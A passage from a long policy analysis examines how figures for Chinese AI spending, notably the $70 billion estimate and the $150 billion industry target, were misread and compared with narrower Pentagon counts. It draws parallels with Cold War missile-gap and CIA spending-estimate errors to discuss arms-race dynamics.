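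On those numbers, China was outspending the Pentagon by more than 17 to 1. Wood and Bowman don't seem to have chosen them for maximum effect, because the $4 billion matches Cornillie's keyword count, and the Pentagon's official figure of $927 million would have raised the ratio to about 75 to 1. The comparison fails because the Chinese figure covers anyone's spending on AI systems, while the Pentagon figure covers one department's research.

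The last step came in December 2019, when an MIT Technology Review article questioning the figure described $70 billion by 2020 as "a number that floats around Washington, DC, circles" for the Chinese government's spending on AI. The article traced the number to a speech by General Jamieson and called its origin "something of a mystery", but Jamieson had not attributed the spending to the government.

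By then CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (Allen, 2019) had also put Chinese government spending on AI in the tens of billions. Of its figure and Wood and Bowman's, one relied on announced investment funds and the other on an estimate that didn't separate public from private money. Anyone who read both could still have thought that they confirmed each other.

No use of the $70 billion figure in testimony to Congress has come to light, although nobody appears to have searched the record systematically.

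### Press coverage of the rebuttal

Acharya and Arnold published their estimate in December 2019 and named Jamieson's figure as the most prominent source of the belief that China was spending tens of billions. They argued against treating the figure as public research money. They did not estimate total Chinese spending on AI systems, so they neither confirmed nor refuted Jamieson's claim.

The press mostly missed this distinction. MIT Technology Review wrote that the analysis confirmed that China's spending was "nowhere near existing claims", which treats an estimate of research spending and an estimate of total spending as if they measured the same thing. The magazine later made its wording more cautious about Chinese military spending, for which the researchers had the least evidence, and added a correction note.

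South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* was more careful. It included the researchers' confidence levels, which were low to moderate for the estimate and moderate to high for ruling out much larger sums. It quoted Jamieson in full and pointed out that a lower figure would undercut some of the assumptions behind calls for more American spending. A notice of the same title on CSET's website (2019) dates the article to 4 December. The Star's version, published the same day under the same title (2019), reported that Beijing had never given a clear figure for its total AI investment.

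CCAS's *China-AI*, a news summary from an Indian research organisation, also introduced errors when it reported the correction. It gave CSET's estimate for civilian research as $90 million to $2 billion, when the actual range was $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion. The summary seems to have combined the lower end in dollars and the upper end in yuan of CSET's range for basic research alone, which was 650 million to 2 billion yuan, or $90 million to $290 million. It also gave $2.7 billion as the estimate for military research, when that was the most CSET's researchers thought possible.

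Other writers accepted that the spending might be lower but denied that this mattered. TNW's *Why China's military AI budget is irrelevant* argued that the same technology could recommend clothes or guide missiles, so it made no difference whether the spending was labelled military or civilian. This is a reasonable objection to separating military from civilian research, but it doesn't justify the $70 billion figure, because Acharya and Arnold's upper estimate includes both.

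### Claims about Chinese spending after 2019

No one is known to have presented the $70 billion as a current figure after the rebuttal. The rebuttal may be part of the reason, but a forecast for 2020 would have stopped being useful after that year anyway.

The belief that China was spending heavily on AI outlasted the $70 billion figure. *China Threatens U.S. Primacy in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 trade magazine article by Tadjdeh, cited officials and analysts who thought China was "putting its money where its mouth is". *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) stated that China's central and local governments were "spending heavily on AI R&D". It cited Colvin and colleagues, who had traced $138 million and declined to estimate a national total. "Spending heavily" is defensible, and Acharya and Arnold use the phrase too, but a reader who checked the source for an amount would have found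 only a lower bound.

For military AI, journalists began to use CSET's later estimate of at least $1.6 billion a year. South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research* gave CSET's range of $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion and the American figures for unmanned systems needed for a fair comparison. Elkind (2023), writing for Fox News in April 2023, left out some of that detail. He reported an industry executive's view that the Pentagon's $1.8 billion request would bring it close to China, which was "reportedly" already spending about $1.6 billion on "military AI development". The $1.6 billion was an estimate of spending on equipment purchases, not development.

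The figure journalists used for China had fallen from $70 billion to $1.6 billion, though the two figures measured different things. Elkind's article still presented the Pentagon's request as a way to keep pace with China in "the arms race of our generation".

In May 2024 Senator Mike Rounds made a larger claim, that China "now spends probably about 10 times more than we do on AI development" (News Nation America, 2024). Rounds was one of four senators calling for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-military AI, partly to compete with China, as Business Insider also reported.

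"We" could mean the US government or the whole country. US federal agencies spent about $3.9 billion on AI research in fiscal 2024. Ten times that would be $39 billion, more than four times the highest estimate for China in 2018. Chinese spending had probably grown since then, but no published estimate of government research supports a total that large. The claim is even harder to defend if Rounds meant whole countries, because American companies were investing far more than Chinese ones. There is no evidence that the ratio came from Jamieson's estimate.

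### The $150 billion industry target

China's cabinet, the State Council, released its AI development plan on 20 July 2017. The plan set targets for the size of the industry, shown here with those for the core industry converted at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

| Target year | Core AI industry | In dollars | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 150 billion yuan | $22 billion | 1 trillion yuan |
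| 2025 | 400 billion yuan | $59 billion | 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | 1 trillion yuan | $147 billion | 10 trillion yuan |

These are targets for what the industry produces and sells. If a company sells 1 billion yuan of speech recognition software to banks, it adds 1 billion yuan to the industry's size without any public money. A government could also spend heavily and still miss the target if customers didn't buy the products.

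On the day of the announcement, TNW's *China says it'll be world AI leader by 2025* (2017) reported that China would raise "government spending on core AI programs" to $22 billion in the next few years and planned to spend nearly $60 billion a year by 2025. Both amounts match the industry targets in the table, so the writer evidently mistook sales targets for planned government spending.

*China thinks it can build better AI than Google* (Pachal, 2017) correctly described the target in its second paragraph as a domestic industry worth $150 billion by 2030. But its first paragraph described China as "willing to bet $150 billion", and its headline referred to "spending tons of money". A reader who stopped after the first paragraph would have mistaken the industry's target size for planned spending.

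Accurate reports were available within days. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) described the trillion yuan as the industry's annual revenue, and Business Standard's *China bets big on artificial intelligence* (2017), a Bloomberg story, described the $59 billion as yearly output. The full English translation followed on 1 August. Jamieson still called the target "cash" a year later.

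The plan's targets for 2020 and 2030 are also easy to confuse when writers omit the currency and the year. The 2020 target is 150 billion yuan, while the 2030 target, usually quoted as $150 billion, is almost seven times as large.

More recent articles cite the industry target alongside spending forecasts. Asia Business Outlook's *China's $98B AI Push Spurs Global Competition and Innovation* correctly describes the $150 billion as the size of an industry. But it calls the government's forecast contribution of up to $56 billion in 2025 a "massive jump from the few billion allocated in earlier years". The $56 billion is Bank of America's forecast for capital spending, while the earlier few billion probably refers to estimates of research spending. If so, much of the jump comes from comparing two different kinds of spending.

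Whole budgets can also be mislabeled as AI spending. China Banking News lists China's 2025 science and technology budget of 1.24 trillion yuan under the heading "Government spending on AI". The text describes the money correctly, but someone who copied the number with its heading would count funding for every field of science as AI spending. The result would be about three times Bank of America's upper figure for government AI spending.

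### How often inflated figures circulate

Nobody seems to have counted how often articles and speeches use inflated figures for Chinese AI spending. Acharya and Arnold write that popular commentary "frequently" confuses the $70 billion with public research spending, but they give only two examples, the articles by Pawlyk and by Wood and Bowman. Pawlyk quoted Jamieson accurately and misled mainly by adding the Pentagon's figures. The claim that the number "floats around" Washington is a journalist's impression. It may well be correct, since people often repeat such figures in meetings that leave no record.

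The known cases can't provide an error rate either, because they come from people who were looking for errors, and correct reports attract no comment. Of the four news reports on the 2017 plan discussed above, one was wrong, one was misleading at the start and two were right, but they were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how common each kind of report was. A proper count would take every article that mentioned the plan or the speech within a set period and classify how each described the money.

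### Who gains from high and low figures

Jamieson's speech also promoted a new Air Force plan for using AI in intelligence work. According to Defense Daily, she said that she would hold a meeting about the plan the following week and that competing with China would require government, industry and universities to work together. A high figure for China made the plan look more urgent, but this doesn't show that she exaggerated, because she would also have had good reason to mention the estimate if she believed it.

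Pentagon offices used the same argument for their budgets. Ashizuka (2019) reported in *Pentagon seeks to triple AI warfare budget to meet China's rise* that the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had requested $268 million for fiscal 2020, roughly triple its previous budget, to counter China's advances. The headline presented one office's request as the whole "AI warfare budget". The $268 million exceeds the $208.8 million in the center's budget line, so it probably included money from elsewhere.

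People who want more spending also benefit from a low figure for their own side. In National Defense's *Pentagon Underinvesting in Artificial Intelligence*, Susanna Blume of CNAS pointed out that the fiscal 2020 request included "just $927 million" for AI, or 0.13 percent of the Pentagon's $718 billion. Wood and Bowman used $4 billion for the same year. Both figures supported the argument that the Pentagon should do more, and each was accurate under its own counting rule.

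Suppliers stand to gain from a large rival because it can lead to contracts. Fortune (2026) described a March conference in Washington where technology executives and lawmakers treated the AI race as an existential battle and brought up China in nearly every session. Govini, whose count appeared in the first reports of Jamieson's speech, sells data analysis to the Pentagon. The Daily Signal later cited a Govini report to argue that America was falling behind China in practical AI, although the Pentagon's AI spending had grown by 150 percent in a few years.

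Market researchers sell forecasts, and striking ones bring publicity. The meaning of their numbers can also get lost when others quote them. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites the research firm IDC for the claim that China's generative AI spending would reach 33 percent of the world's AI investment by 2027, or about $13 billion. If $13 billion were 33 percent, worldwide AI investment would be only about $39 billion. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Either the 33 percent is a share of something else, or the forecast was far too low.

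In China, local officials gain from announcing large sums, as Tianjin did with its 100 billion yuan fund. Acharya and Arnold also point out that the central government was pushing to raise research spending, which would tend to make officials overstate it. American advocates of higher budgets can then quote those inflated claims as evidence of a threat.

A low figure for China would help people who oppose trade restrictions or want to continue joint research. MIT Technology Review cited experts who feared that alarm about China would lead to sweeping export controls, limits on international collaboration and too much emphasis on military AI. The Chinese government may also prefer a low figure for its military, to seem less threatening. An estimate's usefulness to one side is a reason to check its method, but doesn't make it wrong.

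### Why corrections may travel less far

Nobody has measured whether the correction reached fewer people than the original claim. Several news outlets covered it within weeks, but it had some disadvantages.

The $70 billion figure can be quoted without explanation. The replacement was a range of $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion that covered only research, applied to a different year, and had very low certainty, so a speechwriter couldn't simply swap one for the other. The rebuttal also gave no new figure for China's total AI spending, which was what Jamieson had estimated.

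Old articles also stay online. A copy of The Hill's opinion article with a 2023 copyright notice still includes the $70 billion sentence, with no correction. An editor might have seen nothing to correct because the article had not misquoted anyone. The problem was in the comparison, and newspapers rarely issue corrections for flawed comparisons.

Lawmakers sometimes hear better comparisons. In 2026 Kyle Chan told a House committee that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, less than a quarter of what Microsoft spent in 2025. Both figures are for company investment, so they are much more comparable than Jamieson's estimate and the Pentagon's research budget.

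A new large figure from the same year could easily spread the way the $70 billion did. Reuters' *China Prepares $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* reported that the plan was still in early discussions and that details could change. It also reported that large American technology companies would probably spend more than $700 billion on AI in 2026 alone. The headline gives the $295 billion but omits that it covers five years and that officials had not yet settled the plan.

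### What the figures measure

One general estimated total spending on AI systems in China, apparently by all buyers, at $12 billion for 2017 and $70 billion for 2020. The $8.4 billion figure is the upper end of an estimate of Chinese government spending on AI research in 2018. The $150 billion figure is China's target for the yearly output of its core AI industry in 2030, whoever pays for it.

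## What mistaken estimates of a rival do to policy, from the missile gap to AI

In August 1958, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have perhaps 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, they put the number at no more than 25. The true number was probably four. In 1976 the CIA corrected an underestimate, roughly doubling its figure for what Soviet forces cost, but insisted that the forces were no larger than it had thought.

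Commentators have used mismatched figures for Chinese AI to argue for more American spending. No one has shown that these figures led to a larger budget, but the Cold War cases suggest how they could.

### The missile gap

The forecast of 500 missiles was an estimate of the Soviet Union's "technical and industrial capability" to field 100 missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. It was easy to overlook that these figures described capability. In 1959 the columnist Joseph Alsop, citing classified intelligence, put the Soviet total at up to 1,500 by 1963, against 130 for the United States. Air Force representatives, whose service wanted more missiles, thought the Soviets could have more than 800 by then.

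Soviet leaders encouraged the error, with Nikita Khrushchev boasting of missiles rolling off assembly lines, much as Chinese cities later announced AI funds far larger than the money they had raised. Secret American U-2 flights had given President Eisenhower good reason to doubt the high forecasts, but he would not reveal the flights to answer his critics. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1958 and 1960.

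The United States acted before satellites settled the matter. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the Eisenhower administration sped up its missile programmes and arranged to station medium-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey. Congress passed the National Defense Education Act to train more scientists and engineers. In January 1961 President Kennedy ordered faster work on missiles, and in March he asked Congress to pay for 29 Polaris missile submarines instead of 19.

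The false number can't be the whole explanation. A month before the submarine request, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, or that any gap favoured the United States. Submarines were also hard to destroy in a surprise attack, which was a reason to buy them however many missiles the Soviets had. But the correction didn't reverse the build-up. In 1967 President Johnson said satellites had shown that American guesses about enemy missiles were far off, and added, "We were building things we didn't need to build."

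The bomber gap, a few years before the missile gap, shows a more direct link between estimate and budget. In 1956 a U-2 photographed the bombers at one Soviet airbase, and analysts used the count to estimate the size of the whole fleet, unaware that every bomber was at that base. In response to such estimates, the US Air Force built up to more than 2,500 bombers. Researchers take a similar risk when they apply AI's share of a few visible Chinese programmes to the whole budget.

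### The CIA's 1976 revision

The CIA measured Soviet military spending in two ways. It compared the size of the two countries' efforts by estimating what the United States would have to pay, at American wages and prices, to reproduce the Soviet forces. It measured the burden on the Soviet economy by estimating the cost in roubles and dividing that by national output.

The CIA's 1976 revision of its rouble estimate raised its figure for the burden from about 6 percent of output to between 11 and 13 percent. Business Week's *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets* (1977) published the old and new figures for 1975, shown here in billions of roubles. The amounts for weapons and construction are the totals minus the other items.

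| Soviet military spending in 1975 | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Research, development and testing | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| Pay, food and personal equipment | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Maintenance and operations | 4.3 | 11.0 |
| Weapons and construction | 5.5 | 21.0 |
| Total | 27.5 | 52.5 |

The CIA told a congressional subcommittee that virtually its only mistake had been to overrate the efficiency of Soviet arms factories. If a tank cost 200,000 roubles rather than the 100,000 analysts had assumed, spending on tanks would be twice the estimate, but the number of tanks would be the same. On this account, the Soviet Union was no stronger militarily than analysts had thought, and its economy was weaker. Some economists cut their estimates of Soviet growth as a result.

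Business Week doubted that prices explained the whole increase. If Soviet factories were half as efficient as the CIA had assumed, the cost of weapons and construction would double from 5.5 billion roubles to 11 billion, but the new estimate was 21 billion. The magazine suspected that the CIA had also underestimated the quality or number of Soviet weapons. Soviet equipment that Israel captured in the 1973 war had turned out to be more sophisticated than expected. CIA officials replied that their pricing errors were worst for advanced weapons. The CIA said that prices were the main cause of the increase, but it had not shown that they were the only cause.

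The doubled burden was therefore a poor argument for buying more American weapons. The dollar comparison was more useful because it showed a gap between Soviet and American spending. The CIA's *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities 1966-76* put the cost of the Soviet effort in 1976 at about $120 billion, a third more than American spending, or 40 percent more with pensions excluded. A later CIA comparison put the gap for the same year at 50 percent.

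These comparisons priced Soviet conscripts at American wages. The CIA itself cautioned that Soviet planners facing American prices would have chosen a different and cheaper mix of forces. The same problem affects estimates that use purchasing power to convert China's military budget into dollars. Walsh, in *Expenditure Debate*, describes military spending as one of the most persistent topics in the 1970s debate over the balance of power and one of the most intangible measures of strength.

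The gap shrank to about 15 percent by 1983, when the CIA put Soviet costs at $235 billion and American spending at $204 billion. Growth in American spending had accelerated since 1976, while Soviet growth had slowed. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* reports that US intelligence agencies later concluded the slowdown had begun in 1974, two years earlier than they had believed. The timing is consistent with an American response to the declared gap, which would mean the United States was responding to Soviet growth that had already begun to slow. But the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the decline in American forces after Vietnam also pushed budgets up.

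### How a spending error could feed an AI arms race

A mistaken AI figure could start a spending race in five steps:

1. Officials or commentators overstate what the rival spends, for example by treating an industry's sales target as a public budget.
2. They count their own country's spending under a narrower rule.
3. Politicians compare the two numbers and declare a gap.
4. The legislature provides more money, often as part of a package with a much larger headline total.
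5. The rival's officials read the headline, apply a broad rule to it and see a gap of their own.

Suppose two countries each spend $1 billion a year on military AI software, inside programmes that cost $10 billion. Country A counts only its own software but counts country B's programmes in full, so it believes B is outspending it ten to one. A triples its software budget to $3 billion and announces the money as part of a $30 billion package that is mostly drones. Although the two countries started with equal spending and neither made up a figure, officials in B now compare the $30 billion with their own $1 billion of software and see a gap of thirty to one.

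The sequence stops if any step fails. There is good evidence that the first three steps happened with the $70 billion figure, which commentators came to treat as Chinese government spending and compared with Pentagon research alone. A race would also require higher budgets and a response from the rival, and there is much less evidence for those.

### What American officials cite

In Elkind's *Pentagon's $1.8 billion AI request keeps US in 'race to achieve superiority'* (2023), Senator Mike Rounds said that AI funding should rise faster than inflation. He said the same of defence spending in general, so his argument didn't depend on any figure for Chinese AI spending. A year later he compared the two countries' spending, claiming that China spent about ten times as much.

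Official arguments in 2026 relied more on China's military build-up and the speed of technological change. *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael* (2026), ten pages of testimony to a House subcommittee by the Pentagon's technology chief, gives no figure for Chinese AI spending. Michael argued that the United States had to innovate and field equipment faster than its adversaries. The Senate Appropriations Committee justified its 2027 defence bill by citing closer ties among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, low stocks of munitions and slow purchasing.

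A budget document sent to Congress in February cited an "unprecedented Chinese military buildup" to justify $12.6 billion in spending, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Spends More on Surveillance of China’s Subs, Satellites* (2026). The money was mainly for watching Chinese forces and went to surveillance, cyber operations and a classified spacecraft.

When President Trump proposed a $1.5 trillion military budget in January, he cited "very troubled and dangerous times". The Star's *The AI race* (2026) made the connection to AI, placing the proposal amid growing Pentagon concern about China's progress in the technology. That concern may well have influenced the request, but it is about China's capabilities rather than its spending.

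Large American spending figures can also prompt caution. At a Senate hearing in May, Joni Ernst cited the planned rise in the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's funding from $225 million to $55 billion, as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. She said the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons was not designed for how quickly the military was combining them with AI targeting.

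These examples suggest that a correct figure for Chinese AI spending would not have weakened most of the arguments made for the 2027 budget, though they don't come from a systematic search of the congressional record.

### The AI commission's spending targets

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence came closest to setting an official American target for AI spending. Congress created the commission in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, chaired it. Its final report, as quoted by The Washington Times (2021), warned that "China's plans, resources, and progress should concern all Americans."

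The commission recommended doubling non-defence AI research funding every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. It also wanted the Pentagon to raise its AI research spending from about $1.5 billion to $8 billion a year by 2025 (Peterson, 2021, *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative*). Schmidt and the vice chair, Robert Work, thought even these sums were probably too low and expected the federal government to spend hundreds of billions in the coming years.

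The government clearly missed the civilian target. The next table works backwards from $32 billion to each year's amount and compares it with figures from NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). The last column counts all civilian computing research as if it were AI.

| Fiscal year | Commission's path | Civilian AI research | All civilian computing research |
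|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, final | $8 billion | $3.1 billion | $7.6 billion |
| 2025, estimate | $16 billion | $3.3 billion | $8.1 billion |
| 2026, request | $32 billion | $2.2 billion | $4.8 billion |

Even the broadest possible count of this research is below the target in every year. Final spending for 2026 may exceed the request, but it would have to be more than fourteen times the request to reach the target.

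The National AI Initiative Act, which Congress passed two months before the commission reported, set much lower goals, totaling about $1.4 billion for fiscal 2025 across the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy and the standards agency NIST. NITRD estimates that the three spent about $1.5 billion. The Department of Energy spent more than twice its share, while the other two fell short. The act and NITRD may not count exactly the same work, but by this measure the government roughly met the law's goals and fell far short of the commission's.

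The Pentagon target is much harder to check, because the answer depends on the counting rule.

| Count of Pentagon AI in fiscal 2025 | Amount | Compared with $8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| NITRD, AI research | $0.85 billion | About a tenth |
| Pentagon's official request | $1.8 billion | Less than a quarter |
| Deltek, full cost of research programmes that use AI | $19.8 billion | About two and a half times |

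The commission's baseline of $1.5 billion must follow a narrower rule than Cornillie's, which had already produced a count of $4 billion for fiscal 2020 by including the full cost of every research activity that mentioned AI. Deltek's broad count is therefore the wrong test of whether the Pentagon met the commission's target, and the Pentagon probably missed it by a wide margin. But the baseline also doesn't match the official fiscal 2021 request of $800 million for AI alone. Without the commission's counting rule, nobody can say exactly how far short the Pentagon fell.

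Advocates kept using the civilian target to argue for more spending. In 2024 Rounds and three other senators called for the same $32 billion a year. That September, SCSP (2024), a think tank that Schmidt set up after the commission closed, wrote that federal AI research funding fell far short of $32 billion. It did, but the commission had set that target for 2026, and its target for 2024 was $8 billion. CSIS later conceded that the original target might no longer be feasible with research budgets shrinking, but still urged more funding.

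The commission's experience shows that alarm about a rival doesn't automatically raise budgets. The commission was prominent, cited China's resources, and gave Congress a precise number, but funding for civilian AI research reached only about a fifth of the $16 billion that the commission's research targets implied for 2025. The administration then proposed cutting that funding. Military requests grew far more, though much of the increase was for drones and computing, which those targets didn't cover.

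### How Chinese media report American budgets

Chinese readers see the headline figures. In October 2026, the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网) reported in *这次，美防长没点名中国* that the Pentagon had requested $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group, an increase of nearly 24,000 percent.

Without the multi-year reconciliation money, the increase would be about 340 percent. Guancha gave its readers most of the information they needed to see this, explaining that nearly all the money depended on a reconciliation bill, that part of it would be invested over several years, and that some was for defence against drones. On these points it was more careful than some American coverage of the Pentagon's AI and autonomy requests.

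The article also quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who argued that countries now ahead in autonomy, robotics and AI would extend their lead. Anyone who believes this has reason to respond even to a small gap, because it could become permanent while they wait for better figures. Hegseth described a rival's build-up as perhaps unprecedented in world history, but did not name China or cite an AI budget.

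Another Chinese report, *美国防部官员呼吁国会批准新财年国防预算* (2026), from the Global Times website 环球网, described the $1.5 trillion request as the largest in American history and put the increase at about 42 percent, compared with The Star's figure of around 50 percent. It called the sum a request but did not mention that $350 billion of it depended on a separate bill. The article covered the whole defence budget and was mostly about replacing munitions, so it shows how a headline total is repeated but gives no information about AI.

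Neither article called on China to match the American sums. Guancha ended its article with the Chinese defence ministry's standard position that the country's military modernisation is defensive. Articles for the public reveal little about what Chinese planners read or how they budget.

American plans could still affect Chinese ones. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), reports that the Chinese military's most ambitious goal is to match or exceed American military capabilities by mid-century. A planner working towards that goal would have to take a large American programme seriously, and might do the same for an unfunded one. This makes a Chinese response plausible, but no public evidence connects a change in China's AI budget to an American headline.

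### Why spending is a weak measure of military AI strength

People who worry less about bad spending figures often argue that governments don't rely on them much. Policymakers can look at what a rival's systems do, how many advanced chips it can obtain, how many skilled people it employs and how quickly its forces adopt new tools. Even the AI commission, which set large budget targets, also recommended spending perhaps $35 billion on domestic chip factories and passing an updated version of the education act Congress passed after Sputnik.

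Michael's testimony shows that a budget total can reveal little about adoption. The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, attracted 1.4 million users in five months. Nine writers in one army corps used it to write a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, a job that had previously taken six to nine months. Michael had an interest in presenting the platform well, and writing an order faster doesn't necessarily make it better. But if the time saving is real, it came from software that private companies had largely paid to develop, and the Pentagon's AI budget would include only what the department paid to use and adapt it.

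China's military also draws on commercial AI. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports that the authorities can bring civilian AI companies directly into military modernisation, and that DeepSeek has become part of an effort to modernise military healthcare. The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies in February 2026.

TNW drew the strongest conclusion from this overlap in 2019, arguing that all AI is military AI because it is a general science, more like electricity than a particular weapon. If that is right, even a perfectly accurate military total would mislead. China or the United States could report a small military AI budget and still have formidable military AI.

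The argument has limits, because a model that recommends clothes can't guide a missile until someone has collected military data, fitted the software to the weapon, tested it and trained the crew. Those costs appear in military budgets, so a good military total would measure how much a country spends on turning AI into military equipment. Anyone who counts all civilian AI as military also has to do so for both countries. American companies invest several times as much in AI as Chinese ones, so this would turn most claimed Chinese leads in spending into American ones.

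Estimates of capabilities, like estimates of spending, can be badly wrong. The missile gap was a mistaken estimate of weapons, and satellites could settle it because missiles and their launchers are large. Satellites can also photograph a data centre or a drone factory, but they can't show how good the software inside is. The Cipher Brief warns that the real gap in AI capability may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

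Spending figures and other evidence can at least be checked against each other. Specialists who doubted the $700 billion estimate of China's military budget compared it with the number of ships and aircraft China had. Similarly, if an army is said to be adopting AI everywhere, it should be spending money on computers, data and technicians.

### Underestimates are dangerous too

Overestimating a rival wastes money, but underestimating one can also do harm by leaving a country unprepared. The CIA underestimated Soviet military spending for years. In 1974 its director told Congress that the share of that spending going to weapons and construction had fallen from 40 percent in 1960 to 20 percent in 1972. Two years later the agency put the share at about 40 percent throughout the 1970s. Meanwhile, the United States had been negotiating arms limits with a mistaken picture of Soviet priorities.

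The correction depended more on spies than on better economics. One analyst from the CIA and one from the Pentagon's intelligence agency obtained classified Soviet figures. An analyst told Business Week, "I doubt we could ever have caught this by economic analysis." A former head of the Pentagon agency said that officials had wanted to suppress the evidence. A CIA official defended the slow response by saying that people would criticise an agency that changed its estimate every year.

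Critics of the arms race theory made a similar point about missiles. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that American intelligence had systematically underestimated Soviet deployments. If so, inflated estimates could not have driven the whole competition. A 1979 review found that official forecasts from the 1970s were generally accurate on when new multiple-warhead missiles would enter service, but underestimated how quickly the Soviets would improve missile accuracy.

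The same could happen with AI. Public counts of Chinese military AI contracts leave out classified purchases, and nobody outside China knows how large those are. Analysts who had just seen the $70 billion figure discredited might also lean too far towards low estimates.

Deliberately choosing high figures is a poor precaution. A government that overstates a rival's spending on drones may neglect another threat, and it gives the rival a reason to spend more. A range that states what spending it counts lets officials prepare for the upper end without treating it as fact.

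### Documented and plausible effects

Poor figures have had several documented effects. Writers used mismatched AI totals to argue for higher American spending, and reporters repeated some of those totals as comparisons of two governments. An official commission cited China's resources when it set its targets, but it also cited China's plans and progress. Chinese media reported American budget requests in detail, including sums that Congress had not provided.

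Such figures may have made some lawmakers readier to approve AI money, and Chinese planners may have raised their own requests after reading about the Pentagon's. Establishing either would require evidence that the people deciding on a budget used the figure and would have chosen differently without it. Committee debates and internal budget papers might provide this evidence for the United States, but China publishes nothing comparable.

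Such evidence can take decades to appear. The CIA released its file copy of the 1977 Business Week article only in 2011, and still withheld the three pages that preceded it.
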